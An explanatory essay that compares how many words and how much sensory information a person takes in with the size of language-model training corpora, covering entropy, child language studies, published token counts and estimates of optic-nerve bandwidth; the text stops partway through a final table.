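# How much people learn in a lifetime compared with what large language models know

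## Choosing which quantities to compare

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that has learned to continue text. Its ability to answer questions, translate and write code grows out of that skill. People who compare these models with human learners usually start with the number of words each has encountered. A person reaches adulthood having met a few hundred million words, while developers train a leading model on tens of trillions. These figures are sound, but they cover only the words each learner met, not how much it retained, how much it can recall when asked, or how much it needed to see in order to learn. Anyone asking which has learned more must first choose which of these quantities to compare.

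### How a language model learns

Developers first gather a training corpus, the text a model will learn from, mostly from the internet. C4, a public corpus that Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) used in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, draws on more than 365 million web documents. A program called a tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, using a fixed list of words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The list for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 100,278 tokens. Its tokens average 4.79 characters in C4 and 4.16 in a collection of modern poems. An English word and the space after it average about five and a half characters, so a text has somewhat more tokens than words.

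The model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. OLMo 2 1B has about a billion of them. They start at random values, so the model's output is gibberish at first. In each training step, the model receives a stretch of real text and gives every token on its list a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The Allen Institute repeated this step over four trillion tokens to train OLMo 2 1B.

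Nobody tells the model which sentences matter. Training adjusts its parameters to capture spelling, grammar and the capital of Peru alike, because each helps to predict the next token. The model learns some things sooner than others. Scheibner and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters and found that it soon predicted about as well as it ever would from a short stretch of preceding text, but learned much more slowly to use text from thousands of characters back.

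This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. In the shorter stages that usually follow, developers use example answers and rewards to turn a model that continues text into an assistant. The parameters normally don't change when people use the model. It has no copy of the corpus to consult, so unless it has a search tool, its answers come from the parameters and whatever the user types.

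### Bits and entropy

Words and tokens are poor units for measuring a visual memory or a file of parameters, so comparisons usually use bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Two bits are enough to choose among four, and three bits among eight. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) illustrates this with the game Twenty Questions, in which twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one thing among 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million.

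Most choices are not between equally likely options. An outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, which makes one bit for a coin toss, ten bits for a 1-in-1,024 chance and next to nothing for a near certainty. Entropy is the average over all the possible outcomes:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

For a language, this is the average number of binary digits per letter that the most efficient code would need.

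Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the figure for English in 1951 by having a person guess a text one character at a time. One text in his *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* began "There is no reverse on a motorcycle". By his count it had 102 characters, including spaces, and the guesser got 79 of them on the first try. The misses clustered at the beginnings of words. For the word "dramatically" later in the text, the guesser needed eleven tries for the *d* and five for the *r*, but got each of the other ten letters on the first try, so those ten gave the reader almost no information.

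A code that uses more of these regularities encodes the text in fewer bits. In the table below, the first row is an ordinary computer file, the other rows use Shannon's average rates for English, and the last column gives the total for the 102 characters at each rate.

| What the code takes into account | Bits per character | Bits for the text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one byte per character) | 8 | 816 |
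| Only 27 characters are possible | 4.76 | 486 |
| How common each character is | 4.03 | 411 |
| Which characters come in pairs | 3.32 | 339 |
| Which characters come in threes | 3.1 | 316 |
| How common each word is | 2.14 | 218 |
| The preceding 100 or so characters | about 1 (0.6 to 1.3) | about 100 (61 to 133) |

So a text that fills 816 bits of storage holds about 100 bits of information.

The last row rests on about a hundred test letters and a single guesser, and Shannon himself warned of sampling error. Most of the later estimates collected in *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) are higher: 1.25 to 1.35 bits from people betting on the next letter, 1.46 from a compression program and 1.77 from a method that looks for repeated strings. Estimates from language models are lower. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues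 (2026) ran 925 amateur short stories through a model with 70 billion parameters and got the equivalent of 3.7 bits per token. That is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character at the three to four characters per token they assume, or 0.7 to 0.9 at the four to five that Scheibner and colleagues measured.

The figure also depends on the type of text, since poetry is harder to predict than web pages, and on the amount of context. Scheibner and colleagues found that on web text it was still falling slowly after ten thousand characters. One bit per character is a round number, accurate to within a factor of two or so, which is enough for comparisons in which the two sides may differ by a factor of thousands.

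Pretraining is Shannon's game with a program as the guesser. It reduces the average number of bits needed to encode the real next token, given the model's predictions. But bits measure how unpredictable something is, regardless of its worth, so a page of random digits contains more bits than a page of a physics textbook.

### Exposure, retention, production and sample efficiency

Exposure is everything presented to a learner, whether or not the learner notices or keeps it. A person's exposure can be measured in words heard and read, or in waking hours with open eyes. A model's exposure can be measured in the tokens it processed in training, and anyone counting them has to say whether a document the model saw four times counts once or four times. In *The Unexpected Power of Large Language Models*, Andrew Ng compares the words a child has heard with the words in the training data of GPT-3,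 an early large model. This is a clean comparison because both quantities measure exposure.

Retention is what a learner still holds and can use later. A person retains what survives forgetting, and a model retains the information in its parameters, which must be far less than the corpus contained. A billion-parameter model trained on four trillion tokens has 4,000 training tokens per parameter. At one bit per character, that is about 19,000 bits of text for each parameter, which developers usually store in 16 or 32 bits. Much of the text on the web is repetitive, but not enough to close a gap that large, so the model cannot retain most of the wording.

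A learner can know something and still fail to produce it. People get names stuck on the tip of the tongue, and many who cannot recall an answer will recognise it in a list. Models behave similarly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two settings. In the first, the model saw the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and had to supply it. In the second, it had to answer questions without the passage, in two phrasings and in both directions (for example, where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models of 2025, supplied 95 to 98% of the facts in the first setting. They failed on between a quarter and a third in the second when they had to answer without reasoning first. Reasoning before answering cut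 the failures to 11 or 12%.

Some of that gap comes from the scoring, which counted a fact as stored if the model passed either of two tests with the passage in view, but as known only if it passed all four tests without the passage. The scoring cannot explain why reversed questions were harder than direct ones when the models had to produce the answer but not when they could pick it from a list.

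A wrong answer is weak evidence that a learner doesn't know a fact. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model can fail to produce the right answer in a thousand attempts even when its internal workings indicate that it fully knows the fact. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), extra training that rewarded a model's own occasional right answers made them reliable without adding new facts. A comparison of how much a person and a model can produce on demand should therefore count correct answers under stated conditions, including the time allowed, the form of the question and any access to notes or a search engine.

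Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given standard of performance. *BabyAI* (2018), which trained programs to follow instructions in a simulated world, measured it as the minimum number of demonstrations or practice episodes needed to solve a given level, so a smaller number means a more efficient learner. For example, a more sample-efficient person needs fewer hands to master a card game, and a more sample-efficient model needs fewer tokens to reach the same error.

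The number of samples needed to learn a task means little unless one specifies the task, the standard of success and what counts as a sample. In the same experiments, programs that learned by trial and error needed 2 to 10 times as many episodes as programs that copied demonstrations. On two levels, using a different source of demonstrations reduced the number of episodes by a further factor of 1.5 to 2.

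A huge training corpus counts in a model's favour when we compare exposure, but against it when we compare sample efficiency, or how much it learns from each token. People can therefore cite the same trillions of tokens as evidence that models know a lot or that they learn badly, without necessarily disagreeing.

### Three common errors

One error is to compare one side's exposure with the other's retention. A writer might multiply the capacity of the eyes by the seconds in a lifetime, compare the total with the size of a model's parameter file, and conclude that the person has learned more. Comparing the whole training corpus with what an adult can remember makes the same error in the model's favour. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses gather about a billion bits per second, while human behaviour runs at about ten, so this choice alone can change the result by a factor of a hundred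 million. One of their examples shows how little an animal may retain from exposure. Experimenters raised kittens among vertical stripes, and the wiring of the animals' visual cortex changed in response. If the kittens learned perfectly that edges now fell within 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180, they would have gained log₂(180/40), or about two bits, from their entire upbringing.

Raw storage and information content are also easy to confuse. For English text they differ by a factor of about eight, as the motorcycle text showed, and for video the factor can be far larger. Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) responds to the claim that evolution has already "pretrained" people by pointing out that the human genome is only 3 gigabytes, too small to hold anything like the parameters of a leading model. But 3 gigabytes is the size of a text file that uses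 one byte for each of the genome's three billion letters. Because there are only four different letters, two bits are enough for each, which reduces the total to 0.75 gigabytes even before any repetition is removed. The correction happens to help Patel's argument, but it could as easily have hurt it.

The remaining error is comparing a person who already has years of experience with an untrained network. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake and colleagues (2016) discuss a program that learned the video game Frostbite from 924 hours of play and scored less than a tenth of a professional player's score after about two hours of practice. A reviewer objected that the two were not doing the same task, because the player had years of experience with similar problems, while the network had to learn to see before it could learn to jump between ice floes. Lake and colleagues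 agreed and replied that this was their point, since people never start from scratch and machines meant to learn like people should not have to either.

That is a good research programme, but it implies that comparing 924 hours with two does not measure the learning method alone. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that sample efficiency is poorly defined until one states the learner's prior, meaning what it assumes or can already do before the data arrives. The same network can look hopeless when it starts from random parameters and quick when it starts from good ones. Unequal priors can also favour the machine. A pretrained model often picks up an unfamiliar notation from one example, but it would be unfair to compare that with an infant learning its first word.

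Allowing for prior experience does not by itself close the gap. Steven Byrnes, whose views the post discusses, replied in a comment that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. Neither he nor the post's author has run the experiment, but the author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing system could do something close, given about two years of varied driving.

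### An order of work

The first quantity to compare is the number of words each learner encounters, because words are the one kind of input that both certainly share. Sensory input comes next, in a separate column, because its size depends heavily on how one measures it. The next two quantities are estimates, in bits, of how much a person retains and how much a model's parameters can store. Neither estimate measures what a person or model can recall when asked, so the next step is to put the same questions to both. Finally, one can train models on about as much language as a child encounters and see how much of the difference remains.

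Any remaining gap needs an explanation before anyone draws conclusions about general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform the wide range of intellectual tasks that people can. The LessWrong post describes two writers who take the gap as a sign that current algorithms lack something fundamental. One infers that human-level AI might one day train on a single gaming graphics card, while the other thinks human-level AI is not close at all.

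## How many words a person and a model are exposed to

Developers count every token they feed into a model, but researchers estimate how many words a child is exposed to by extrapolating from a few hours or days of recordings to years.

### Counting the words a child hears

Much of the best evidence comes from LENA, a small recorder that a child wears all day in the front pocket of special clothing. Software sorts the sound into categories such as adult speech, the child's own voice, other children, television, noise and silence. It then estimates the number of words in the clear adult speech from the pattern of vowels and consonants. When LENA's developers checked it against 70 hours of human transcription, its word counts were only 2% lower on average. The sorting was less accurate. The software's labels for adult and child speech matched the transcribers' only about 68 to 82% of the time,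 mainly because it discards stretches it classifies as noise or overlapping speech.

The LENA researchers recorded 329 English-speaking families around Denver, with children aged between two months and four years, and kept 3,213 full days of sound. Adults spoke an average of about 12,700 words near each child in a 12-hour day, or 1,060 an hour. The count was somewhat higher in the first few months but otherwise did not change with age, which makes it easier to extrapolate. It varied a lot between families, with twice as many words in a home one standard deviation above the average as in a home one standard deviation below it. In another set of home recordings, of children aged two to four, the daily count ranged from 3,177 to 45,478 words.

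*The home language environment and early language ability in rural Southwestern China* notes that LENA excludes words from televisions and other devices. LENA also leaves out other children's speech and words read silently, but it counts adult talk near the child whether or not it is addressed to the child.

Human transcribers can tell who is speaking to whom, but they are slow. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) puts the English part of CHILDES, the main public archive of transcribed conversations with children, at about 29 million words. Many research groups built it over decades, yet a single child in a talkative home could hear that many words in three years. Estimates from transcripts therefore have to extrapolate from short visits, which can mislead. When researchers recorded 44 infants in both hour-long videos and day-long audio, they counted two to four times as many nouns per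 minute in the videos. The day-long recordings include the quiet stretches when nobody is playing with the baby.

### The 30-million-word gap

The best-known extrapolation of this kind comes from the psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley, whose team visited 42 American families for an hour a month until the children were three. According to Brookes Publishing's page for their 1995 book, *Meaningful Differences in the Everyday Experience of Young American Children*, a child in a professional family would have heard almost 45 million words by the age of four, and a child in a family on welfare 13 million. The difference became famous as the "30 million word gap".

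The sample was small for such a large claim, with six families in the poorest group and 13 in the richest. Hart and Risley also tended to record in the early evening, when families talk a lot, and then multiplied that hour's word count by 14 to estimate the total for a 14-hour day. The LENA researchers recorded whole days and found a much smaller gap between high- and low-income groups, about 4 million words by the age of four, according to the American public radio station WBGO (2018). They could get close to 30 million only by comparing the most talkative 2% of families with the quietest 2%.

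Sperry, Sperry and Miller (2019), in *Reexamining the Verbal Environments of Children From Different Socioeconomic Backgrounds*, went further and used home observations of 42 children in five American communities to dispute that poor children hear fewer words at all. The poorest children in South Baltimore heard 1.7 times as many words an hour as Hart and Risley had reported for poor children, according to WBGO. In a reply to critics, Sperry (2018) reported that in a low-income African American community in the rural South, the main caregivers alone directed 1,838 words an hour to their children, nearly as many as the professional parents in Hart and Risley's study.

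Golinkoff, Hoff and colleagues argued in *Language Matters* that this was not a refutation, because Sperry's team had no group as highly educated as Hart and Risley's professionals. That is a fair objection to the claim about a gap between classes, but it doesn't explain why the counts for poor families differed so much. Golinkoff and colleagues also objected to counting overheard speech, because to learn from it a toddler has to stop what it is doing, follow an exchange that doesn't involve it and guess what the speakers have in mind. In one study of 29 Spanish-learning toddlers, vocabulary correlated with the amount of speech addressed to the child but not with the amount of overheard adult talk.

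A comparison with models should count overheard speech, because the totals for models include even the spam and boilerplate that filters missed. Counting only speech addressed to the child would make the human total smaller and the gap larger, drastically so in some cultures. Among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia, Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues estimated in 2017 that people spend less than a minute per daylight hour talking to children under four.

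The disputed difference between rich and poor in the number of words they are exposed to is a factor of three or four. That matters a great deal for education policy, but it barely affects this comparison, because a model is exposed to tens of thousands of times more words than a person.

### From infancy to adulthood

Few people have tried to extend these counts to a whole childhood. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, gave bounds rather than an average. He took about a million words a month as a soft upper bound on the speech around a child, and about 100,000 a month as a lower bound for children who grow up with little talk. The resulting totals, with his rounding, are these:

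| | By age 5 | By age 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, no reading | 6 million | 30 million |
| Upper bound, speech only | 60 million | 200 million |
| Upper bound with heavy reading | – | 400 million |

In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) kept his earlier monthly range and gave 30 to 40 million words as an approximate upper bound by the age of three. To compare his models with a typical child, he pooled 42 children from Hart and Risley's study and Sperry's and got an average of 1,537 words an hour. With 12 hours of exposure a day, that makes 561,000 words a month, or 20 million by the third birthday. His hourly rate is almost 50% higher than LENA's, even though his covers only speech to the child and LENA's includes overheard adult speech. Short visits probably account for much of the difference.

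Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Once Upon a Time* that a child has met between 100 million and 1 billion words by the age of 13, a range they say they extrapolated from the LENA study. But 12,700 words a day for 13 years comes to about 60 million. Television, school and books could raise that above 100 million. Listening alone could not raise it to 1 billion, because someone talking at 150 words a minute for all 16 of a child's waking hours each day would say only 680 million words in 13 years.

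A simple calculation to the age of 18 uses 2,000 words an hour, the rate that Patel assumes in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, and 16 waking hours a day:

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

The figure of 210 million words is too high for adult speech alone, because 2,000 words an hour is nearly double LENA's hourly count and small children sleep for much more than eight hours a day. It is a reasonable estimate of everything a person hears and reads, including classmates, lessons, television and messages.

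### School and reading

School takes up about a tenth of a person's waking hours before 18. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, puts compulsory instruction in primary and lower secondary school at about 7,600 hours on average. Continuing at the same pace to 18 gives roughly 10,000 hours, out of the 105,000 waking hours in the calculation above. If someone speaks for half of each lesson at 150 words a minute, those hours contain 45 million words. The calculation already includes 20 million words for those hours, so accounting for school more carefully raises the total by about 25 million words, or 12%.

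Reading varies far more from person to person. In a study published in 1988, Richard Anderson, Paul Wilson and Linda Fielding asked 155 American fifth-graders to record how they spent their time outside school, and estimated how many words the children read. The last column below assumes a child keeps up the same pace for 12 years.

| Position among the children | Words read per year | Over 12 years |
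|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 51,000 | 0.6 million |
| Median | 601,000 | 7 million |
| 90th percentile | 2.4 million | 28 million |
| 98th percentile | 4.7 million | 57 million |

The true totals may well be higher, because teenagers read faster than ten-year-olds and these figures leave out reading in class and predate the smartphone. The figures still suggest that Frank's 2023 allowance for reading was generous. He assumed two or three 100,000-word books a week, or more than 10 million words a year, which is at least twice what the keenest children in the sample read. Reading outside school added about 3% to the 210 million words for the median child and about a quarter for the keenest.

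A low estimate, based on Frank's lower bound of 100,000 words a month and no reading, is 22 million words by age 18. A high estimate, based on his upper bound of a million words a month plus 10 million words of reading a year from age six, is about 340 million, roughly 16 times as many. Uninterrupted speech in every waking hour until 18 would amount to 950 million words, so nobody could hear a billion by that age.

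### The size of training corpora

The figures for models are exact where developers publish them. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 2020. In 2024, Meta used 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest version of Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3. In 2025, Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen 3 models, and Meta reported about 22 trillion for Llama 4 Maverick and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout.

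Comparing these token counts with a person's exposure means converting them to words. At the rates given earlier for English web pages, a word takes about 1.15 tokens. The table uses that rate for every model and divides the resulting word counts by each of the three human totals.

| Model | Training tokens | Ratio to 340 million words (high) | Ratio to 210 million words | Ratio to 22 million words (low) |
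|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.3 trillion | 780 | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 trillion | 10,000 | 17,000 | 160,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 38,000 | 61,000 | 600,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | 40,000 | 65,000 | 630,000 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22 trillion | 57,000 | 91,000 | 890,000 |
| Qwen 3 | 36 trillion | 93,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 million |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion | 100,000 | 170,000 | 1.6 million |

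The middle ratio grew more than a hundredfold in five years, entirely because models were trained on more text. In 2023, Frank wrote that the gap was at least three orders of magnitude for the most literate adults and up to five for children, based on GPT-3 and other models trained on at most a few trillion tokens. For the models of 2024 and 2025, the gap is more than four orders of magnitude even for a heavy reader.

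Patel calls the gap "close to a million fold". He divides "10s to 100s of trillions" of tokens by 200 million, but does not say where he got the range for the corpora. Dividing 10 trillion tokens by 200 million gives a ratio of 50,000, and dividing 100 trillion gives 500,000. A ratio of a million would require 200 trillion tokens, five times the largest corpus in the table. Some company may have trained on that much, but the published figures support a ratio closer to a hundred thousand for an ordinary adult. Patel's figure does fit a person at the very bottom of the human range.

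### What distorts the ratio

The number of tokens per word depends on the text. Frank's collection of child-directed speech has 24 million words and about 47 million tokens, or nearly two tokens per word. This may be partly because short utterances need a lot of punctuation. If one token in the training corpus equals half a word, the Llama 3.1 ratio drops from 65,000 to about 37,000. Patel treats 200 million words as 200 million tokens, which inflates the gap by 15% at the web-page rate.

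A training corpus also contains much that no single person would read. Meta described the Llama 3.1 mixture as roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% computer code and 8% text in languages other than English. Excluding the code and the other languages lowers the ratio to about 48,000, and counting only the general knowledge lowers it to 32,000. Qwen 3's corpus spans 119 languages and dialects, and the Llama 4 figures include images as well as text. An estimate of how much English a learner needs in order to speak it should leave out code and other languages, but an estimate of how much material lies behind everything the model can do should include them.

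Repeated text can enter the count in two ways. The same press release or licence notice appears on thousands of web pages, and developers remove many of the copies before training, but they define a copy differently. Developers may also train a model on the same text several times. OpenAI collected about 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, the figure Frank uses, but trained it on 300 billion drawn from them, going through Wikipedia about three times and using less than half of its largest collection of web pages. The amount of text collected and the amount a model is exposed to can differ much more in small experiments. One of the models that Mayer Martins and colleagues use for comparison went through 100 million words ten times, so it was exposed to a billion. In the word-learning experiments that Frank published in 2026, the models went through their 24 million words up to 20 times. Counts for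 children include repetition too. If a parent reads the same picture book every night for a month, the usual methods count its words all thirty times, so a consistent comparison would also count every time a model goes through its text.

It is also unclear whether to count a learner's own output. LENA's adult word count leaves out what the child says, but Frank kept children's utterances in his training text because children hear themselves and because a conversation is strange to read with one side missing. For models, the question arises after pretraining. Patel describes how developers often have a model attempt a problem hundreds or thousands of times and then train it on the attempts that worked. The totals in the table exclude these tokens, which the model learns from but also wrote itself.

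The biggest unknown is the size of the corpora that developers don't disclose. In 2023 Frank had to rely on a leak for one company's total, 3.6 trillion tokens, and most totals published since then come from companies that release their models for download. Those totals may be a poor guide to the size of the corpora behind the leading closed models. An undisclosed corpus of 100 trillion tokens would raise the middle ratio to about 410,000, a larger change than any of the adjustments above.

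The largest uncertainty about human exposure concerns people who take in unusually little language. A hearing child at Frank's lower bound has heard 6 million words by the age of five. Llama 3.1 processed more than two million times as many, yet Frank points out that even a child with much less language than others can learn the rules of a new board game at school. Patel gives the example of deaf people who communicate only through signing and reading, who he says take in far fewer than 200 million words. The hearing child is a better example because a count of spoken words leaves out signing, which is also language. A deaf child of fluent signers may see about as much language as a hearing child hears.

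## How much the senses add

Words are a small part of what a child is exposed to. A child also sees, hears and touches things through every waking hour. Whether this makes up for the trillions more tokens a language model receives depends on where one counts the bits along the path from the eye to an action.

### LeCun's estimate

The best-known argument that it does comes from Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist. In slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard, he compared a four-year-old with a large language model. Each of the two optic nerves, which connect the eyes to the brain, has about a million fibres. LeCun assumed that a fibre carries 10 bytes a second and that a child has been awake for 16,000 hours by the age of four, or 11 hours a day:

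2,000,000 × 10 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes

LeCun's estimate of the child's sensory data comes to 1,150 terabytes. He put the model's training data at 20 terabytes, assuming 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, so the child receives more than 50 times as much data. According to *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read those tokens, but LeCun still considers text too scarce and too narrow a channel to teach a system how the world works.

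LeCun has since changed both numbers. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a version in which the text comes to about 100 terabytes and the child has seen about the same amount. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* shows that the child's figure comes from multiplying one megabyte a second for the optic nerve by the same 16,000 hours. The product is 58 terabytes before rounding, which is less than the text. LeCun concludes from both versions that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. If that conclusion holds at both 50 to 1 and 1 to 1, it can't depend much on the ratio of sensory data to text.

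### Correcting the estimate

The LessWrong post on sample efficiency revises LeCun's first version and extends it to the age of 12, when a child has been awake for about 200 million seconds. The table applies the post's corrections one at a time.

| Figures used | Vision (trillions of bits) | Text (trillions of bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's, extended to age 12 | 32,000 | 160 | 200 |
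| 10 bits a second per fibre, instead of 10 bytes | 4,000 | 160 | 25 |
| Allowance for the overlap between the eyes | 2,400 | 160 | 15 |
| 40 trillion tokens, instead of 10 trillion | 2,400 | 640 | 4 |
| 4 bits of information per token, instead of 16 bits of storage | 2,400 | 160 | 15 |

The two corrections to the estimate for text cancel out. Corpora have grown fourfold since LeCun's slides, but a token stored in 16 bits holds only about four bits of information, because it averages four characters at one bit each. The whole drop from 200 to 15 therefore comes from the lower estimate for the eye.

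Some of these inputs are less certain than others. The post counts the two eyes as 1.2 eyes because they see much the same scene, but that figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. The 40 trillion tokens are the training data for Llama 4 Scout and include images. Using Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion tokens instead would make the final ratio 38.

LeCun would object to removing redundancy. He grants that video is far more repetitive than text, but he argues that self-supervised learning, in which a system hides part of its data and learns to predict it from the rest, needs that repetition because nothing can learn to predict pure noise. This is a good reason not to treat predictable input as worthless, but it applies equally to text, which is also redundant. The argument also makes a count of bytes less useful as evidence, because JEPA, the method LeCun proposes, is designed to ignore visual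 detail that nobody could predict.

### Measurements of the optic nerve

The largest correction in the table, from bytes to bits, is based on an experiment with guinea pigs. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, recorded the electrical pulses, or spikes, of ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. They showed the retina short films that imitated the motion an animal sees when it shifts its gaze, moves through a scene or watches something move. Each film ran 60 to 100 times. Any variation in the spikes between showings of the same film had to be noise, so they subtracted its entropy from the total entropy of the spikes. The remainder, which was the information about the film, averaged 6 to 13 bits a second depending on the type of cell.

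A guinea pig's optic nerve has about 100,000 fibres. Koch and colleagues estimated how many there were of each type and, from that, a rate of 875,000 bits a second for the whole nerve, or just under nine per fibre. They did not measure a human eye, but if human fibres carry information at the same rate, a million of them would transmit almost nine megabits a second. That is close to the one megabyte (eight megabits) a second in LeCun's later version.

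The total is probably too high as a measure of information, for reasons that Koch and colleagues partly acknowledge. They added up the cells' rates as if each cell were independent, although neighbouring cells respond to overlapping parts of the scene. They assigned an average rate to the fibres whose type they had not classified, about 30% of the total. They looked for patterns only in stretches of at most 40 milliseconds, so their method counts a minute of staring at the same wall as a minute of new information. The figure of one bit per character for text, by contrast, already leaves out what a reader could predict. Treating vision the same way would bring the ratio down from 15, though nobody knows by how much.

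Studies of other animals have found similar rates per cell. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports a median of 7.5 bits a second in awake mice, compared with 6.2 for retinas removed from the animal. The rate also depends on the stimulus. Some rabbit ganglion cells transmitted only 2 to 3 bits a second in response to flashing spots, according to *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses*, while an earlier guinea-pig experiment found averages of 13 and 21. All of these rates are well below LeCun's original figure of 80 bits a second.

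Zheng and Meister give larger figures for the eye because they estimate the most it could carry. A cone, one of the cells that detect colour and fine detail, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the six million in one eye can transmit 1.6 gigabits a second. For the optic nerve, Zheng and Meister multiply a million fibres by 50 spikes a second and two bits per spike, which gives 100 megabits a second "or less". The cells that Koch and colleagues recorded averaged only 3 to 8 spikes a second during natural scenes, which accounts for most of the difference. Information also doesn't increase in proportion to the firing rate. In the awake mice, the cells fired 34 times a second, but each spike carried about a third of a bit.

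### Ten bits a second

At the far end of the path, Zheng and Meister estimate that people act on about 10 bits a second. Their method is to give someone a task and count only the differences that matter to it. For a typist, pressing a different key matters, but pressing the same key a millisecond later does not. In symbols, with A for the person's possible actions and C for the context, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far:

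I = H(A) − H(A|C)

The information rate of a behavior is the entropy of the actions minus the entropy that remains once the context is known. The remaining entropy comes from the performer's errors and is zero for a perfect performance. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and English has about one bit per character, so the rate is about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister told The Transmitter that this means the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

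Typing might be slow only because fingers are. To test this, they looked for tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, the player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, and in one record attempt the player inspected it for 5.5 seconds, which works out at 11.8 bits a second with hardly any movement. These are some of the other rates they collected:

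| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes (world record) | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest rank | about 7 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards (record) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects, in half-second bursts | 30 to 50 |

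The figure of ten bits a second is a rounded summary of estimates that span a factor of ten. Some of the higher estimates are also too high. The 39 bits a second for speech includes much of the redundancy of language, as Zheng and Meister note, and *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites an estimate of 13 bits a second at the level of words. The figures for reading are based on the number of letters the eye covers at each pause. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, put ordinary reading of non-fiction at 238 words a minute, which would be about 22 bits a second. These differences matter little here because sensory input is millions of times larger.

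Most people feel that they take in far more than this at a glance. Zheng and Meister think this is because we find detail wherever we choose to look, even though vision is poor a few degrees from the centre of gaze. They found one serious counterexample, a 1970 report of a person who could memorise patterns of 10,000 random dots after viewing each for two minutes, a rate of close to 100 bits a second. They doubt the report because no supporting ones followed.

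### Unconscious learning and movement

A person might still learn from the rest of the input without being aware of it. Zheng and Meister respond with the example of the kittens in the striped room, which gained only about two bits. They explain that millions of images can add very little because the statistics of a scene are nearly the same in every part of it. The brain does not have to learn separately about edges at the top left and the bottom right. The retina also repeats about a hundred types of cell across its whole surface, so a single adjustment can change the processing everywhere.

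This is persuasive for the early stages of vision. But a striped room offered almost nothing else to learn, so the example is weak evidence about skills such as walking or catching a ball, which people acquire without being able to describe what they have learned. Zheng and Meister allow that subconscious input could shape the brain by a route that bypasses the limit, but say nobody has convincingly proposed one.

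Published criticism has focused on movement. Xie and Alanwar summarise a formal comment on the paper by the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who accept the limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski believe this control occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei had earlier called the finding on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information flow* (2025).

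Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, estimates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second. It assumes that 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions and that the body updates them ten times a second, which gives 14 × log₂ 10 × 10. The calculation also treats the joints as independent and every position as equally likely. A walking person's movements are quite predictable, so the real figure for these joints would be lower, although including finer movements would raise it.

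The two sides are partly measuring different things. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) uses the Rubik's cube to show how. The solver makes a few choices a second about which face to turn, and Zheng and Meister count the bits in those choices. Each turn also requires the solver to position the fingers, steady the grip and correct by touch, but this doesn't add to the count because it all serves the same choice. Jiang considers it an open question whether the brain also contains a faster stream of plans or meanings that never reaches behaviour.

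### What the choice does to the ratio

The next table multiplies each rate by the same 200 million waking seconds and compares the result with the same text corpus. The corpus contains 40 trillion tokens at four bits each, or 160 trillion bits.

| Where one counts | Bits per second | Bits by age 12 | Compared with the text corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones of one eye, at capacity | 1.6 billion | 320,000 trillion | 2,000 times more |
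| One optic nerve, at capacity | 100 million | 20,000 trillion | 125 times more |
| Both optic nerves, natural scenes | 12 million | 2,400 trillion | 15 times more |
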